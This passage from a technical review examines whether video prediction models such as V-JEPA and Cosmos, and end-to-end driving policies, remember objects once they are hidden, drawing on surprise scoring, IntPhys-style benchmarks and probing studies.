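The simplest method has the network predict the next image and measures surprise as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual pixels. This counts every pixel equally. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) point out in *IntPhys 2019* that a model could predict well where objects go and still get their colour or texture wrong.

Other researchers compare latent features, the numbers a network uses internally to describe a stretch of video. The network predicts the features of the coming frames, then computes features from the frames that actually arrive. Training can strip unpredictable detail out of these features, so less of the error comes from it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define this version for a network called V-JEPA:

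$$S_t = \lVert\, p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\rVert_1$$

The encoder $f$ turns $C$ frames of the video $V$ into features, and the predictor $p$ uses them to predict the features of the next $M$ frames. A second encoder, $g$, computes the actual features of those $M$ frames. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual features. The window moves forward two frames at a time, and the clip's score is either the average or the highest value over all windows.

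If a model outputs probabilities, researchers can measure its surprise as the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the new observation and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. In the van example, a model that had tracked the woman would give a probability of 0.7 to her being in view after four seconds. Its surprise would be 0.36 if she appeared and 1.2 if the pavement were empty. A model with no memory of her would give a probability of at most 0.02 to anyone appearing, the example's invented rate for a person behind a parked van. Its surprise would be at least 3.9 if she appeared and almost zero if the pavement were empty. Researchers can therefore tell whether the model kept track of her by checking which outcome has the higher surprise.

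The usual summary is pairwise accuracy, the share of $N$ matched pairs in which the impossible clip has the higher surprise:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[S(\text{impossible}_i) > S(\text{possible}_i)\big]$$

The bracket counts as one when the inequality holds and zero otherwise. Guessing gives 50%.

### Matched clips and early models

Riochet and colleagues built their benchmark, IntPhys, from sets of four clips. In the simplest test of object permanence, a clip opens with one or two objects, and a screen rises to hide them, then drops to show one or two objects. The four combinations give two possible clips, in which the number of objects stays the same, and two impossible clips, in which it changes. The two pairs contain exactly the same frames in different combinations, so no single frame shows whether a clip is possible.

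Suppose two objects are harder to predict than one. The invented scores below compare a network that retains nothing from the start of the clip with one that retains the number of objects.

| Clip | Possible? | Surprise without memory | Surprise with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, then one | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One object, then two | No | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Two objects, then two | Yes | 0.56 | 0.56 |
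| Two objects, then one | No | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Without memory, the network is right only about the clips that open with one object, so its accuracy is 50%. With memory, it is also right about the clips that open with two.

This works because each comparison stays within one scene. If a possible clip from a busier scene scored 0.70, no single cut-off could separate the possible clips from the impossible ones. Riochet and colleagues therefore also report an absolute score, which compares clips across scenes and is much harder to do well on. The absolute score is also closer to the situation in driving, because a car sees only one version of each event.

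The benchmark's own networks predicted object outlines rather than pixels. On the permanence clips, the better one had a pairwise error rate of 7% to 9% when the change happened in plain view, but about 50% when it happened behind the screen. Predicting 35 frames ahead instead of five did not help with hidden changes. Half of the benchmark's impossible events happen in plain sight, according to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020), so a network like this can score about 70% overall while retaining no information about hidden objects.

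*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presents ADEPT, a model with built-in memory. ADEPT turns each image into a list of rough shapes and keeps many weighted guesses about where the objects are, which together approximate a belief state. A physics simulator advances every guess in time, including guesses about hidden objects. Surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the new observation, and a clip's score is the highest surprise it produces.

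The test set had 1,512 clips in eight scenarios, including versions of the rotating screen and of Wynn's dolls. ADEPT ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 47% to 63% for three networks without explicit objects. Smith and colleagues asked 60 people to rate some of the clips, and ADEPT came close to human accuracy in six of the eight scenarios. ADEPT scored 73% on IntPhys's permanence clips.

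PLATO (Piloto et al., 2022) also represents objects separately, but learns its physical expectations from visual experience (Xu and Cai, *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, 2026). It came with a test set, Physical Concepts, which *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) calls very similar to IntPhys.

### V-JEPA and the harder benchmark

Garrido and colleagues tested whether a network needs built-in object representations. V-JEPA learns from ordinary video by predicting the features of masked parts. Without training on the test clips, it reached 98% pairwise accuracy on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, both simulated, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses film of real objects. VideoMAEv2, a similar network that predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks.

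The IntPhys result depends on a small but consistent difference in surprise, which averaged about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones on the permanence clips. On the larger private test set, the biggest V-JEPA model made errors on fewer than 1% of pairs, even when the violation was hidden. When it classified clips one at a time, its error rate on permanence was 8% for visible violations and 28% for hidden ones, compared with 18% and 30% for people.

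This result may not require memory for hidden objects. Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths and, on IntPhys, kept the lowest surprise for each starting frame. With a context of two frames, the network predicts the next fourteen. If those two frames show the object, the network can forecast across a short occlusion without having to keep track of the object through images that don't show it. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the network may struggle when a ball appears early in the context and is then hidden. A driving policy faces that harder case, because new images keep arriving while the woman is behind the van.

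*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which every test involves occlusion, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks. Its 1,416 clips have realistic lighting and backgrounds. In many, the camera moves, for instance behind a barrier and back. Occlusion seen from a moving car is more like this than like a screen rising in front of an object.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
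|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering in words | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

These 2025 scores overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues report the best of about a dozen settings for most models. On a held-out set, where they ran each model once with its best settings, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%. That set has 86 scenes with two pairs each, and guessing on 172 pairs would score between about 42% and 58% in 95% of cases.

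Bordes and colleagues suggest that the drop is partly due to models having to remember for longer, but scenery and camera movement also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory. Researchers have since scored the same clips in other ways. *PhiZero* (2026), for example, compares the likelihoods that a world model assigns to the two clips in a pair.

### Teleported and recoloured objects

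In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used surprise to check a small world model built for control. The model predicts the features of the next frame from recent frames and the chosen action. They tested it on a dot moving between two rooms, a dot pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm moving a cube. For each task they made one unaltered sequence, one in which an object suddenly changed colour, and one in which objects jumped to random positions.

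Surprise rose sharply after the jumps in all three tasks (p < 0.01). It rose less after the colour changes, and not significantly. Two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM, also showed a rise in surprise after both jumps and colour changes in the two dot tasks. In the cube task, PLDM's rise was weak and not consistently significant, and DINO-WM showed no significant rise after either change.

Maes and colleagues treat LeWorldModel's weak reaction to colour as a sign that it is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. That may be useful for pushing blocks, but in traffic the colour of a coat may be the only sign that the person who comes out from behind a van is not the one who went behind it.

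### What an average can hide

V-JEPA divides each pair of frames into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. If it predicts eight frames, the average error covers 784 patches. Suppose a violation affects ten patches and raises the error in each by 0.07, while the other 774 each have an error 0.001 lower in the impossible clip than in the possible one. The ten patches add 0.70 to the total and the rest subtract 0.77, so the impossible clip gets the lower average and the model is marked wrong, even though its error rose sharply where the violation occurred.

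The opposite mistake is also possible, because an impossible clip may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the violation. Garrido and colleagues found a case in InfLevel when they relabelled some clips so that the network no longer had to remember an earlier demonstration. A cup catches a falling object in the possible clip, but in the impossible one the object falls through the cup and bounces on the table in a way that is hard for any network to predict. Accuracy rose under the new labels for both trained and untrained networks. Untrained networks also reached 58% on GRASP's tests of support, where one object rests on another.

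Small changes elsewhere in the picture also altered some models' answers. Bordes and colleagues rendered some scenes three times, with differences in the clouds or video compression that viewers would hardly notice.

### Scoring only where the violation appears

Xu and Cai dealt with the averaging problem by marking where and when each violation becomes visible. They started from object masks, which record the pixels that an object covers in each frame. The violation begins at the first frame in which the masks of the possible and impossible clips differ. In each frame from then on, the violation's region is the pixels where the two clips' masks differ. Xu and Cai marked every V-JEPA patch that overlaps this region. IntPhys 2 has no suitable masks, so they made some with a segmentation tool.

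They then computed the difference in mean error between the impossible and possible clips over three sets of patches: all predicted patches, all patches during the violation, and only the marked patches.

Xu and Cai tested four V-JEPA models. Two small ones had learned from head cameras worn by young children. Xu and Cai trained one of these on recordings from BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours. The other, from Su, Legris and colleagues' *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), had learned from SAYCam, about 472 hours of video of three children's lives. Of the two large models, one had learned from about two million general videos and the other from about 22 million.

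For the BabyView model after 10,000 training steps, the global and local scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, or 28.7%.

| | Correct by local score | Wrong by local score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by global score | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong by global score | 24 | 60 |

In one pair, the local difference was 0.069 in the right direction, but the global difference was −0.017. In another, the global score was barely positive, at 0.0007, while the score for the marked region was −0.032.

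Local scoring did not uncover a hidden ability in this model. Its accuracy was 44% with global scoring and 47% with local scoring, both slightly below chance. The disagreement between the two scores also depended on the stage of training. They agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% after 12,000 steps and 89% again at the end, when accuracy was still near 50%.

Local scoring changed some of the other results more. The SAYCam model's accuracy on continuity fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from errors outside the marked region. Accuracy for the large model trained on two million videos rose from about 68% to 73%. On directional inertia, which concerns an object's direction of motion, all four models were below 50% with both scoring methods.

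Some error outside the region may still result from the violation. V-JEPA's encoder processes the context and future frames together, so a patch's features can depend on what happens elsewhere.

Local scoring also doesn't remove the effect of motion. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a larger error for the possible clip than for the impossible one, even in the place where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suspect that this was because an object was moving in the possible clip and missing from the impossible one, but they have not tested this. The same could happen at the van, since a walking woman is harder to predict than an empty pavement, even for a model that has kept track of her.

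One remedy is to compare clips that end with the same images. For example, both could end on an empty pavement, but only in one did someone walk behind the van earlier. Since the final images match, any difference in error has to come from what the model retained from earlier in the clip. But Xu and Cai's method would find no region to mark in such a pair, because it relies on differences between the final images.

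### What high and low surprise can mean

In Maes and colleagues' tests, the objects that jumped were visible before and after the jump. A network can detect such a jump by comparing neighbouring frames, and LeWorldModel had a history of only one frame in the room task and three frames in the other two tasks. Its reaction to the jumps is therefore not evidence that it would keep track of an object hidden for four seconds.

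Low surprise is harder to interpret. With ADEPT, researchers can look for the cause by inspecting its estimates for each object. In one clip, a screen rotated through an object behind it, but ADEPT got the screen's angle wrong and kept representing the object underneath. In another, an object ended up on the wrong side of a solid wall. ADEPT's vision system located it correctly, but its scoring ignored the wall and treated the short distance as a measurement error. Surprise stayed low in both clips even though ADEPT still represented the object. An end-to-end network has no list of objects to inspect, so a low score, like an infant's equal looking times, could mean either that the expectation is missing or that the test failed to detect it.

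A good score does not prove that a model keeps track of hidden objects. Riochet and colleagues warn that their test, IntPhys, does not measure how well a system can use its understanding of physics. For the models examined in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), accuracy on IntPhys did not correspond to whether the network still represented a hidden object.

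## What video models keep of a hidden object

Because a low surprise score is ambiguous, Xie and Alanwar, in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examine what a network predicts for the hidden region itself. They had first tried measuring surprise on films of magic tricks, but V-JEPA 2's prediction error followed the amount of motion on screen rather than the moments viewers had rated as surprising.

### The belief probe

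Like V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 pairs an encoder with a predictor that fills in features for patches the encoder did not receive. Xie and Alanwar used both as released and tested them on simple computer-drawn scenes of a ball moving along a row at constant speed. Each scene has two versions, or worlds, that are identical up to a chosen frame. After that frame, the ball continues along the row in the "present" world and vanishes in the "absent" world, and the two worlds differ only inside the strip that the ball moves through.

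From that frame on, they removed the strip from the encoder's input and had the predictor fill it in. They also ran the encoder on each complete world, strip included, and checked which world's features were closer to the filled-in strip. Everything outside the strip is the same in both worlds, so apart from a general bias, the filled-in strip can be closer to the present world only if the predictor uses earlier frames that showed the ball. The main result is the share of 60 scenes in which the filled-in strip was closer to the present world, calculated for each step of two frames, or 0.27 seconds.

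This share does not show how close each decision was, so they also computed a signed distance:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

Here $\hat{z}$ stands for the filled-in features, and $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$ for the encoder's features of the two complete worlds. The value of $e$ is 1 when $\hat{z}$ equals $z_{\text{present}}$, $-1$ when it equals $z_{\text{absent}}$, and 0 when it is equally far from both. In practice $e$ stays near zero, because errors unrelated to the ball add to both distances.

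The network could fill in a ball for reasons other than memory, so the probe needs controls. In one, the scene never contains a ball, which measures any bias towards answering "present". In another, called the exit control, a ball rolls out of the frame as the strip disappears. If the network still fills in a ball, it predicts one somewhere in the scene without keeping track of where the ball went. In a third, the ball stops where it was last seen, which distinguishes a network that predicts continued motion from one that predicts a stationary ball. In the van example, the equivalent scenes would be an empty pavement, a woman who walks away round a corner, and a woman who stops at the near end of the van.

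### A moving ball is lost within 0.3 seconds

The table gives results for ViT-H, the middle of three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The "copy" rows show what a network would score by repeating the features from the last view before the strip disappeared.

| Share of scenes read as "present" | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
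| Control for moving ball: never drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Control for stationary ball: never drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |

The probe detects the moving ball in the predictor's output in 92% of scenes at the first step, but the ball is lost by the next. Some of that 92% is bias, since the probe also detects a ball in 30% of scenes that never had one. The smallest and largest models show a similar drop, from 58% to 0% for the smallest and from 98% to 17% for the largest. When ViT-H's output is compared with versions of the scene where the ball keeps moving, has stopped, or is absent, it is closest to the version with no ball in 60% to 97% of scenes from 0.8 seconds on.

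ViT-H does better when the ball is stationary, but still much worse than copying the last view, so working out where a moving object has gone isn't its only difficulty.

The features keep some trace of the hidden ball. Between 0 and 0.27 seconds, the signed distance falls only from +0.014 to −0.030, which is enough to change the decision in nearly every scene. With no ball ever drawn, it is −0.094. Xie and Alanwar also measured the filling's position on the line from the absent world (0) to the present world (1). For the moving ball, it was at 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after nearly three seconds, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 when no ball was drawn. The exit control gave almost the same values as the never-drawn control, so the trace is specific to the ball's position. It resembles the weak memory that Munakata and colleagues proposed for infants.

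### What the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

These scenes hide the ball by withholding part of the picture from the network, with no visible object blocking the ball. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran another test in which an opaque box closes over the ball, moves or stays put, and later opens. The predictor has to fill in the inside of the open box.

The encoder has the information this requires. A linear probe trained on its features detects a visible ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball has a radius of four pixels. While the box is closed, a probe on the box's features detects whether it contains a ball, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 throughout the 3.5 seconds tested.

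The predictor makes little use of this. When the box had moved and stayed closed for about half a second, a ball-detecting probe trained on the encoder's output found the ball in 2% of the predictor's outputs, and after longer delays it never found it. Yet a new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from the controls almost perfectly. The predictor's output therefore depends on what went into the box, but lacks the features the encoder produces for a visible ball in that place.

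Similarly, a planner that has learned to brake for the features of a visible pedestrian may not respond if the network represents her differently once she is hidden.

The encoder's success is also weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because the encoder processes the whole clip at once. When it computes features for the closed box, it can directly use the frames in which the ball went in. A policy that keeps only a small state from frame to frame has no access to those earlier frames.

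### The exception under heavy masking

V-JEPA 2 was trained with the same blocks hidden in every frame, covering about 90% of the picture, while the main test hides one strip from a certain moment and leaves the rest visible. When Xie and Alanwar matched the training conditions more closely, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with readings of 87% to 100%, after which the readings dropped to 27%. The other two model sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

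They suggest that when most of the picture is visible, the predictor fills a gap from the patches around it at the same instant, and that ViT-H uses the past only when it has few such patches. Another test, in which the ball reappeared in the last four frames, fits this explanation. The readings changed only in the hidden step right next to the reappearance, from 0% to 15%. But they haven't shown that the explanation is correct. The main test is more relevant to a car, because cameras supply a full picture of the street around the van.

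### Other kinds of video model

VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels instead of features, did no better. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not reconstruct it at all.

Nvidia's video generator Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts each piece of a video from earlier pieces, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it gave to a ball and to an empty space when the box opened. They report the difference in log-probability, measured in nats, minus the same difference for a control, and a positive value indicates memory.

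When the box stayed put, Cosmos favoured the ball by 20.7 nats after 1.07 seconds and 18.7 after 2.13 seconds, relative to the exit control. When the box moved, the values were −2.7 and −10.3. The ball had gone into the box, but Cosmos gave it no more probability of being there than a ball that had left the scene.

Cosmos had registered only that there was a ball in the scene, not that the moving box contained it. Using only the never-shown control would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the moving box scored +20.1 nats compared with a box in a scene without any ball. A driving policy could pass a similarly weak test by slowing down because it had recently seen a pedestrian, regardless of where she went.

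These two models had smaller tests than V-JEPA 2. Cosmos was tested on 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than it was trained on.

### Training a model to keep the object

Xie and Alanwar kept ViT-H's encoder unchanged and trained its predictor for 3,000 steps on drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The probe then classified the ball as in the box in every test scene, even after 2.93 seconds, and in at most 2% of control scenes. A high score was expected because the same drawing program produced the training and test scenes. With natural video as the background, the probe classified the ball as in the box in 85% to 97% of test scenes.

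Xie and Alanwar describe the result as a prior, an assumption the predictor now applies to every scene, because contrary evidence did little to change it. When the last frames showed an empty strip, the trained predictor still filled in a ball for most of the gap before those frames. It had learned to keep the ball in its belief state but not to correct that state using later observations. A driving policy that did the same might keep braking for the woman even when it could see that she had gone.

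The same training raised ViT-H's accuracy on the IntPhys benchmark from 84.2% to 93.3%. Three other training programmes also raised the score, although none of them taught the predictor to fill in a box's contents, so the gain does not show that memory for hidden objects improves IntPhys scores.

| Training scenes, ViT-H | IntPhys accuracy | Moving hidden ball at 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 84.2% | 3% |
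| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 58% |

Training on motionless scenes gave almost as high an IntPhys accuracy as training on normal motion, but it left the predictor poor at keeping track of a moving ball. Training on jumping objects gave lower IntPhys accuracy but made the predictor better at keeping track of the ball. None of the three kinds of training taught the predictor to keep track of a ball in a closed box. Their ranking on IntPhys also changed under a different scoring rule. So in these models, higher IntPhys accuracy does not imply better memory for hidden objects.

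Training on natural video gave mixed results. In one version, the predictor learned to fill in regions that disappear partway through a clip. It then continued to represent a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds and a stationary one to the end of the test, but it mostly placed the moving ball where it had vanished. At 0.8 seconds, in 77% of scenes its prediction was closest to a ball that had stopped at that point, and in 18% it was closest to one that had kept moving. The same error would leave the woman at the near end of the van.

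In another version, Xie and Alanwar continued training the smallest model, including its encoder, with regions hidden for the whole clip. The model kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, and in two of three runs it placed the ball further along its path more often than at the point where it had vanished. But it was bad at keeping a stationary ball. So what a model keeps depends on how it was trained, though they did not isolate which part of the training matters.

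Another test used real footage of hands closing, with a coin drawn on the open palm. Here the encoder itself no longer represented the coin once the hand had closed. After training on clips with and without a coin, the predictor filled in a coin whenever the hand had held one, even if the coin had been taken away before the hand closed. Adding clips of removed coins and also training the encoder corrected this on the eight test events from the same collection, but accuracy on IntPhys then fell to about 30%, well below chance. For a driving policy, the equivalent of the removed coin is a pedestrian who goes behind the van and then visibly walks away.

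The main results all come from drawn scenes with a single moving ball. Nobody has yet run the probe on real video of objects passing behind one another, or on a model with built-in memory, which could show what a perfect score looks like.

### Interrupting generated video

Another approach is to have a model generate a video in which something goes out of view and comes back. This tests the model's output, so it can cover commercial models whose internal features are not public.

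*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduced STEVO-Bench, a benchmark of 225 tasks. Each task starts with a picture and a written instruction that sets off a process, such as water pouring into a glass or an air mattress deflating. Partway through, something blocks the view, the lights go out, or the camera turns away. When the view returns, the process should have moved on without breaking the laws of physics, and the rest of the scene should be intact.

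The best models, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, succeeded on 8.7% and 8.1% of tasks. The process usually stopped while out of view, advancing in only 17.4% and 13.1% of cases. Four models that let the user steer the camera succeeded on none of the tasks. Ma and colleagues also tested VMem, a model with an explicit memory module. It recalled the opening scene accurately but kept it unchanged, so storing what a scene looked like did not help the model predict what had happened since.

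Most of the failure to advance comes from the interruption rather than from an inability to generate the processes. When Ma and colleagues ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro without the interruption, leaving the process in full view, it advanced in 84.6% of cases and the whole task succeeded in 46.2%, compared with 17.4% and 12.4% with the interruption. (The interrupted figures are somewhat higher than the average of the two models' main scores.)

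Lu, Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test, WRBench, in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), using 9,600 videos from 23 models. Its scenes include people and animals. In one, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and it should be on the bed when the camera turns back. In many videos the camera barely moved or the hidden subject never reappeared, so only 2,073 videos could be scored on what had happened out of view.

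On those videos, most models scored between 0.55 and 0.7 for whether the returning person, animal or object was in the right state. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about each video, and the score averages the probabilities of its answers, so 0.6 does not mean that 60% of videos were right. In one family of models, going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered the score from 0.657 to 0.621. Scores were lower for events that changed something in place, such as folding it, and slightly higher for events that moved it to a new place.

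Lu and colleagues conclude that models resume a scene from where they left it. Their scores are weaker evidence for this than the comparison in STEVO-Bench. Of the 23 models, 14 scored higher on state after returning than on state while in view. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of videos, but they don't show that going out of view made the models worse.

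*World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures into four types. An object that should leave the picture stays stuck in it, or it leaves and then never comes back, comes back unchanged, or comes back in a state that looks plausible but doesn't follow from what happened. For a hidden pedestrian, the last type may be the hardest to catch, because a single frame would look normal.

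To fix this, they generate a second, panoramic video alongside the main one, so that whatever leaves the main view keeps moving in the panorama. They trained the system partly on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The system keeps generating a view of the hidden object, so it does not have to remember the object in the usual sense. But the panorama is a prediction, and for a real car it could be wrong about where the woman went.

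### Who judges the videos

STEVO-Bench and WRBench both use language models that can process video for scoring. For STEVO-Bench, Ma and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with three human annotators on 180 videos. Gemini agreed with a human annotator on whether a process had advanced 79.5% of the time, compared with 74.7% for two human annotators.

Most of the videos fail this criterion, so a judge could reach high agreement by nearly always answering no. On a measure that corrects for this, where guessing scores 0.5, Gemini scored 0.64 and people scored 0.62. The automatic judge is about as good as a person, but neither is very reliable. Their unreliability matters more for small differences between models than for the large gap between interrupted and uninterrupted videos.

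Lu and colleagues checked their judge against human comparisons of video pairs. The rank correlation was 0.66 for state after returning and 0.48 for state while in view. In just eight of 136 pairs, the judge clearly preferred the video that people thought was worse on state after returning.

In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reject language models as judges altogether, arguing that these models have gaps in the basic physical knowledge being tested. Choi and colleagues object that language models mostly assess whether a video looks plausible. Their method instead estimates each object's three-dimensional position before it leaves view and after it returns, and compares its displacement with the correct one. This would suit traffic, where a pedestrian's position matters more than how convincing she looks, but it depends on accurate depth estimates.

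### A generator trained on hidden objects

Zhang and colleagues used human raters and also tested whether training can improve a video generator. They built 150 kinds of animated scene in which, for example, balls roll through tunnels, screens cover rows of objects, or cups swap places while one of them hides a ball. Each kind has 10,000 versions, making 1.5 million clips. A model receives the first half of a clip and has to generate the second half, where the hidden object should reappear or the result of a collision should appear.

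They trained a version of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano on these scenes, called it PWM-WROP, and compared it with 13 other models. Twenty people, who did not know which model had made which video, chose the better of two continuations in 361 comparisons. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, with an average of 1,500. PWM-WROP came third with 1,680, behind two commercial models tied at 1,724, but the margin of error is too wide to say which of the three is best. It came first among models that extend a clip from its last frame, where the next best scored 1,457. It ranked first at keeping a covered row of objects intact but eighth at collisions.

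It is unclear how much of this is due to the training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in architecture, and they did not include the original Cosmos3-Nano in the comparison, so there is no score from before the training. The test also used the same 150 kinds of scene as the training, and the other models had not trained on them. Raters judged natural motion and fit to the instructions along with permanence, so a high rating does not directly measure whether a model kept track of a hidden object.

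### Do models hold more than they show?

A video model that generates the wrong outcome might still have the right one in its internal activity. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested this in three video diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. They ran the process backwards on existing clips of physically possible and impossible events, recorded the activity in each layer, and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of clip apart. The probes on the best model averaged 81% across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. A linear probe on the compressed video that the models take as input did no better than chance, so they concluded that the models build up the information themselves.

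Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes this last step because a linear probe can miss information that is there in another form. Ghorbani took the compressed input of one of the models, Wan 2.1, and computed how much each part of the picture changed from frame to frame, ignoring the direction of change. A linear probe on these values picked the possible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs, but scored only 62% when judging clips one at a time, as Esmati and colleagues' probes did. So the input contains some of the information, but the model may still make it much easier to read.

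Ghorbani also ran a more careful comparison on models that generate human movement. These models estimate the final movement at each stage, and probes on their internal layers seemed to predict the body's balance better than the estimate did. That advantage disappeared once Ghorbani tuned the readout of the estimate as carefully as the probes. The probes remained better only at predicting how fast a jumping body would fall, and this advantage faded as the estimate improved.

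Neither study is specifically about hidden objects. A probe that detects impossible clips may be responding to a visible jump or a change of shape. Esmati and colleagues also found that the layers where plausibility was easiest to read were not the ones where adding noise made the generated video most implausible. So finding information in a layer doesn't show that the model's output depends on it.

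### From predicting video to driving

These networks fill in or generate video rather than drive, so whether they keep a hidden object does not affect any braking decision. V-JEPA 2 has a version that takes actions into account and is used for planning, but Xie and Alanwar did not test it.

Most of the hidden things were also balls, boxes, cups and liquids. WRBench includes people and animals, but its written instructions specify what they will do. If the instruction is that a cat jumps onto a bed, the model only has to complete the jump while the camera is turned away. A car gets no such instruction about the woman behind the van, so it has to allow for her walking on, stopping or turning back.

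## Whether training gives a policy reason to remember

Unlike a video model, which is trained to predict, a driving policy is trained to act, and this is a reason to expect it to remember hidden agents even if nobody designs it to. The best action sometimes depends on an agent that is now hidden, and training rewards the best action. The network can carry the information from when the agent was in view to when it matters, so training should produce a network that does this, unless it finds a simpler solution that scores nearly as well.

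If the right action depends on whether a pedestrian walked behind a van earlier, a policy that always acts correctly must retain that fact in some form. But training optimizes the average score, and a policy can get these rare drives wrong and still have an excellent average.

### How little a rare case is worth

Most driving policies learn by imitation. Training penalises the difference between the policy's output and what a demonstrator did, so a situation influences training in proportion to how often it occurs. Nguyen and colleagues use a Waymo test set that over-samples rare, safety-critical events, which make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Agents that were seen and then hidden can account for only some of these events.

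A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the penalty is the squared error in speed. The demonstrator passes a parked van at 10 metres per second, or at 5 if someone has just walked behind it, which happens at one van in fifty. A policy without memory does best by predicting the average, 9.9 metres per second. The average penalty for having no memory is

$$q\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

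where $q$ is the share of all driving spent beside such a van, $p$ is the chance that someone went behind it, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two speeds. If $q$ is one in a thousand, this comes to 0.00049. A steady error of 0.1 metres per second throughout the drive costs 0.01, about twenty times as much. So training can bring the penalty close to its minimum and still leave a policy that slows by only 0.1 metres per second for a pedestrian it has just seen disappear.

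Memory is worth even less if the demonstrator slows beside every van, because $\Delta$ then shrinks.

### High scores from the car's own motion

Common tests do little to expose the problem. An open-loop test compares a planned path with a recording of a human driver's path, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. They built a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives only the ego vehicle's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. They compared it with UniAD, with a similar end-to-end design called VAD, and with their own simple camera-based planner.

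| Planner on nuScenes | Average path error | Collisions | Crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| BEV-Planner, current images only | 0.57 m | 0.73% | 3.98% |
| BEV-Planner, plus four earlier timesteps | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |

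Given blank images, the planner VAD detected nothing, but its path error grew by only nine centimetres. Halving the speed reading, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 metres. A planner that can do without seeing the street has little need to remember what it saw there. But the blank images raised VAD's collision rate by more than half, so the cameras contributed something that the path error barely reflects.

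The last two rows show the effect of adding earlier images to a version of BEV-Planner that has no access to the car's speed. These images could help it estimate the car's motion as well as remember agents. Adding them reduced the path error by two centimetres and the collision rate by 0.14 percentage points, but even this small gain may have nothing to do with remembering hidden agents.

Newer benchmarks make this shortcut less effective. On NAVSIM, which scores planned paths for progress and safety, Nguyen and colleagues list 65.6 points for a network that receives only the car's own state, 86.4 for their camera policy and 94.5 for human drivers. On a harder version, the network without cameras scores 12.7 and their policy scores 31.4. These tests reward using camera input, but a policy can use the current frame without remembering the previous one.

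### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

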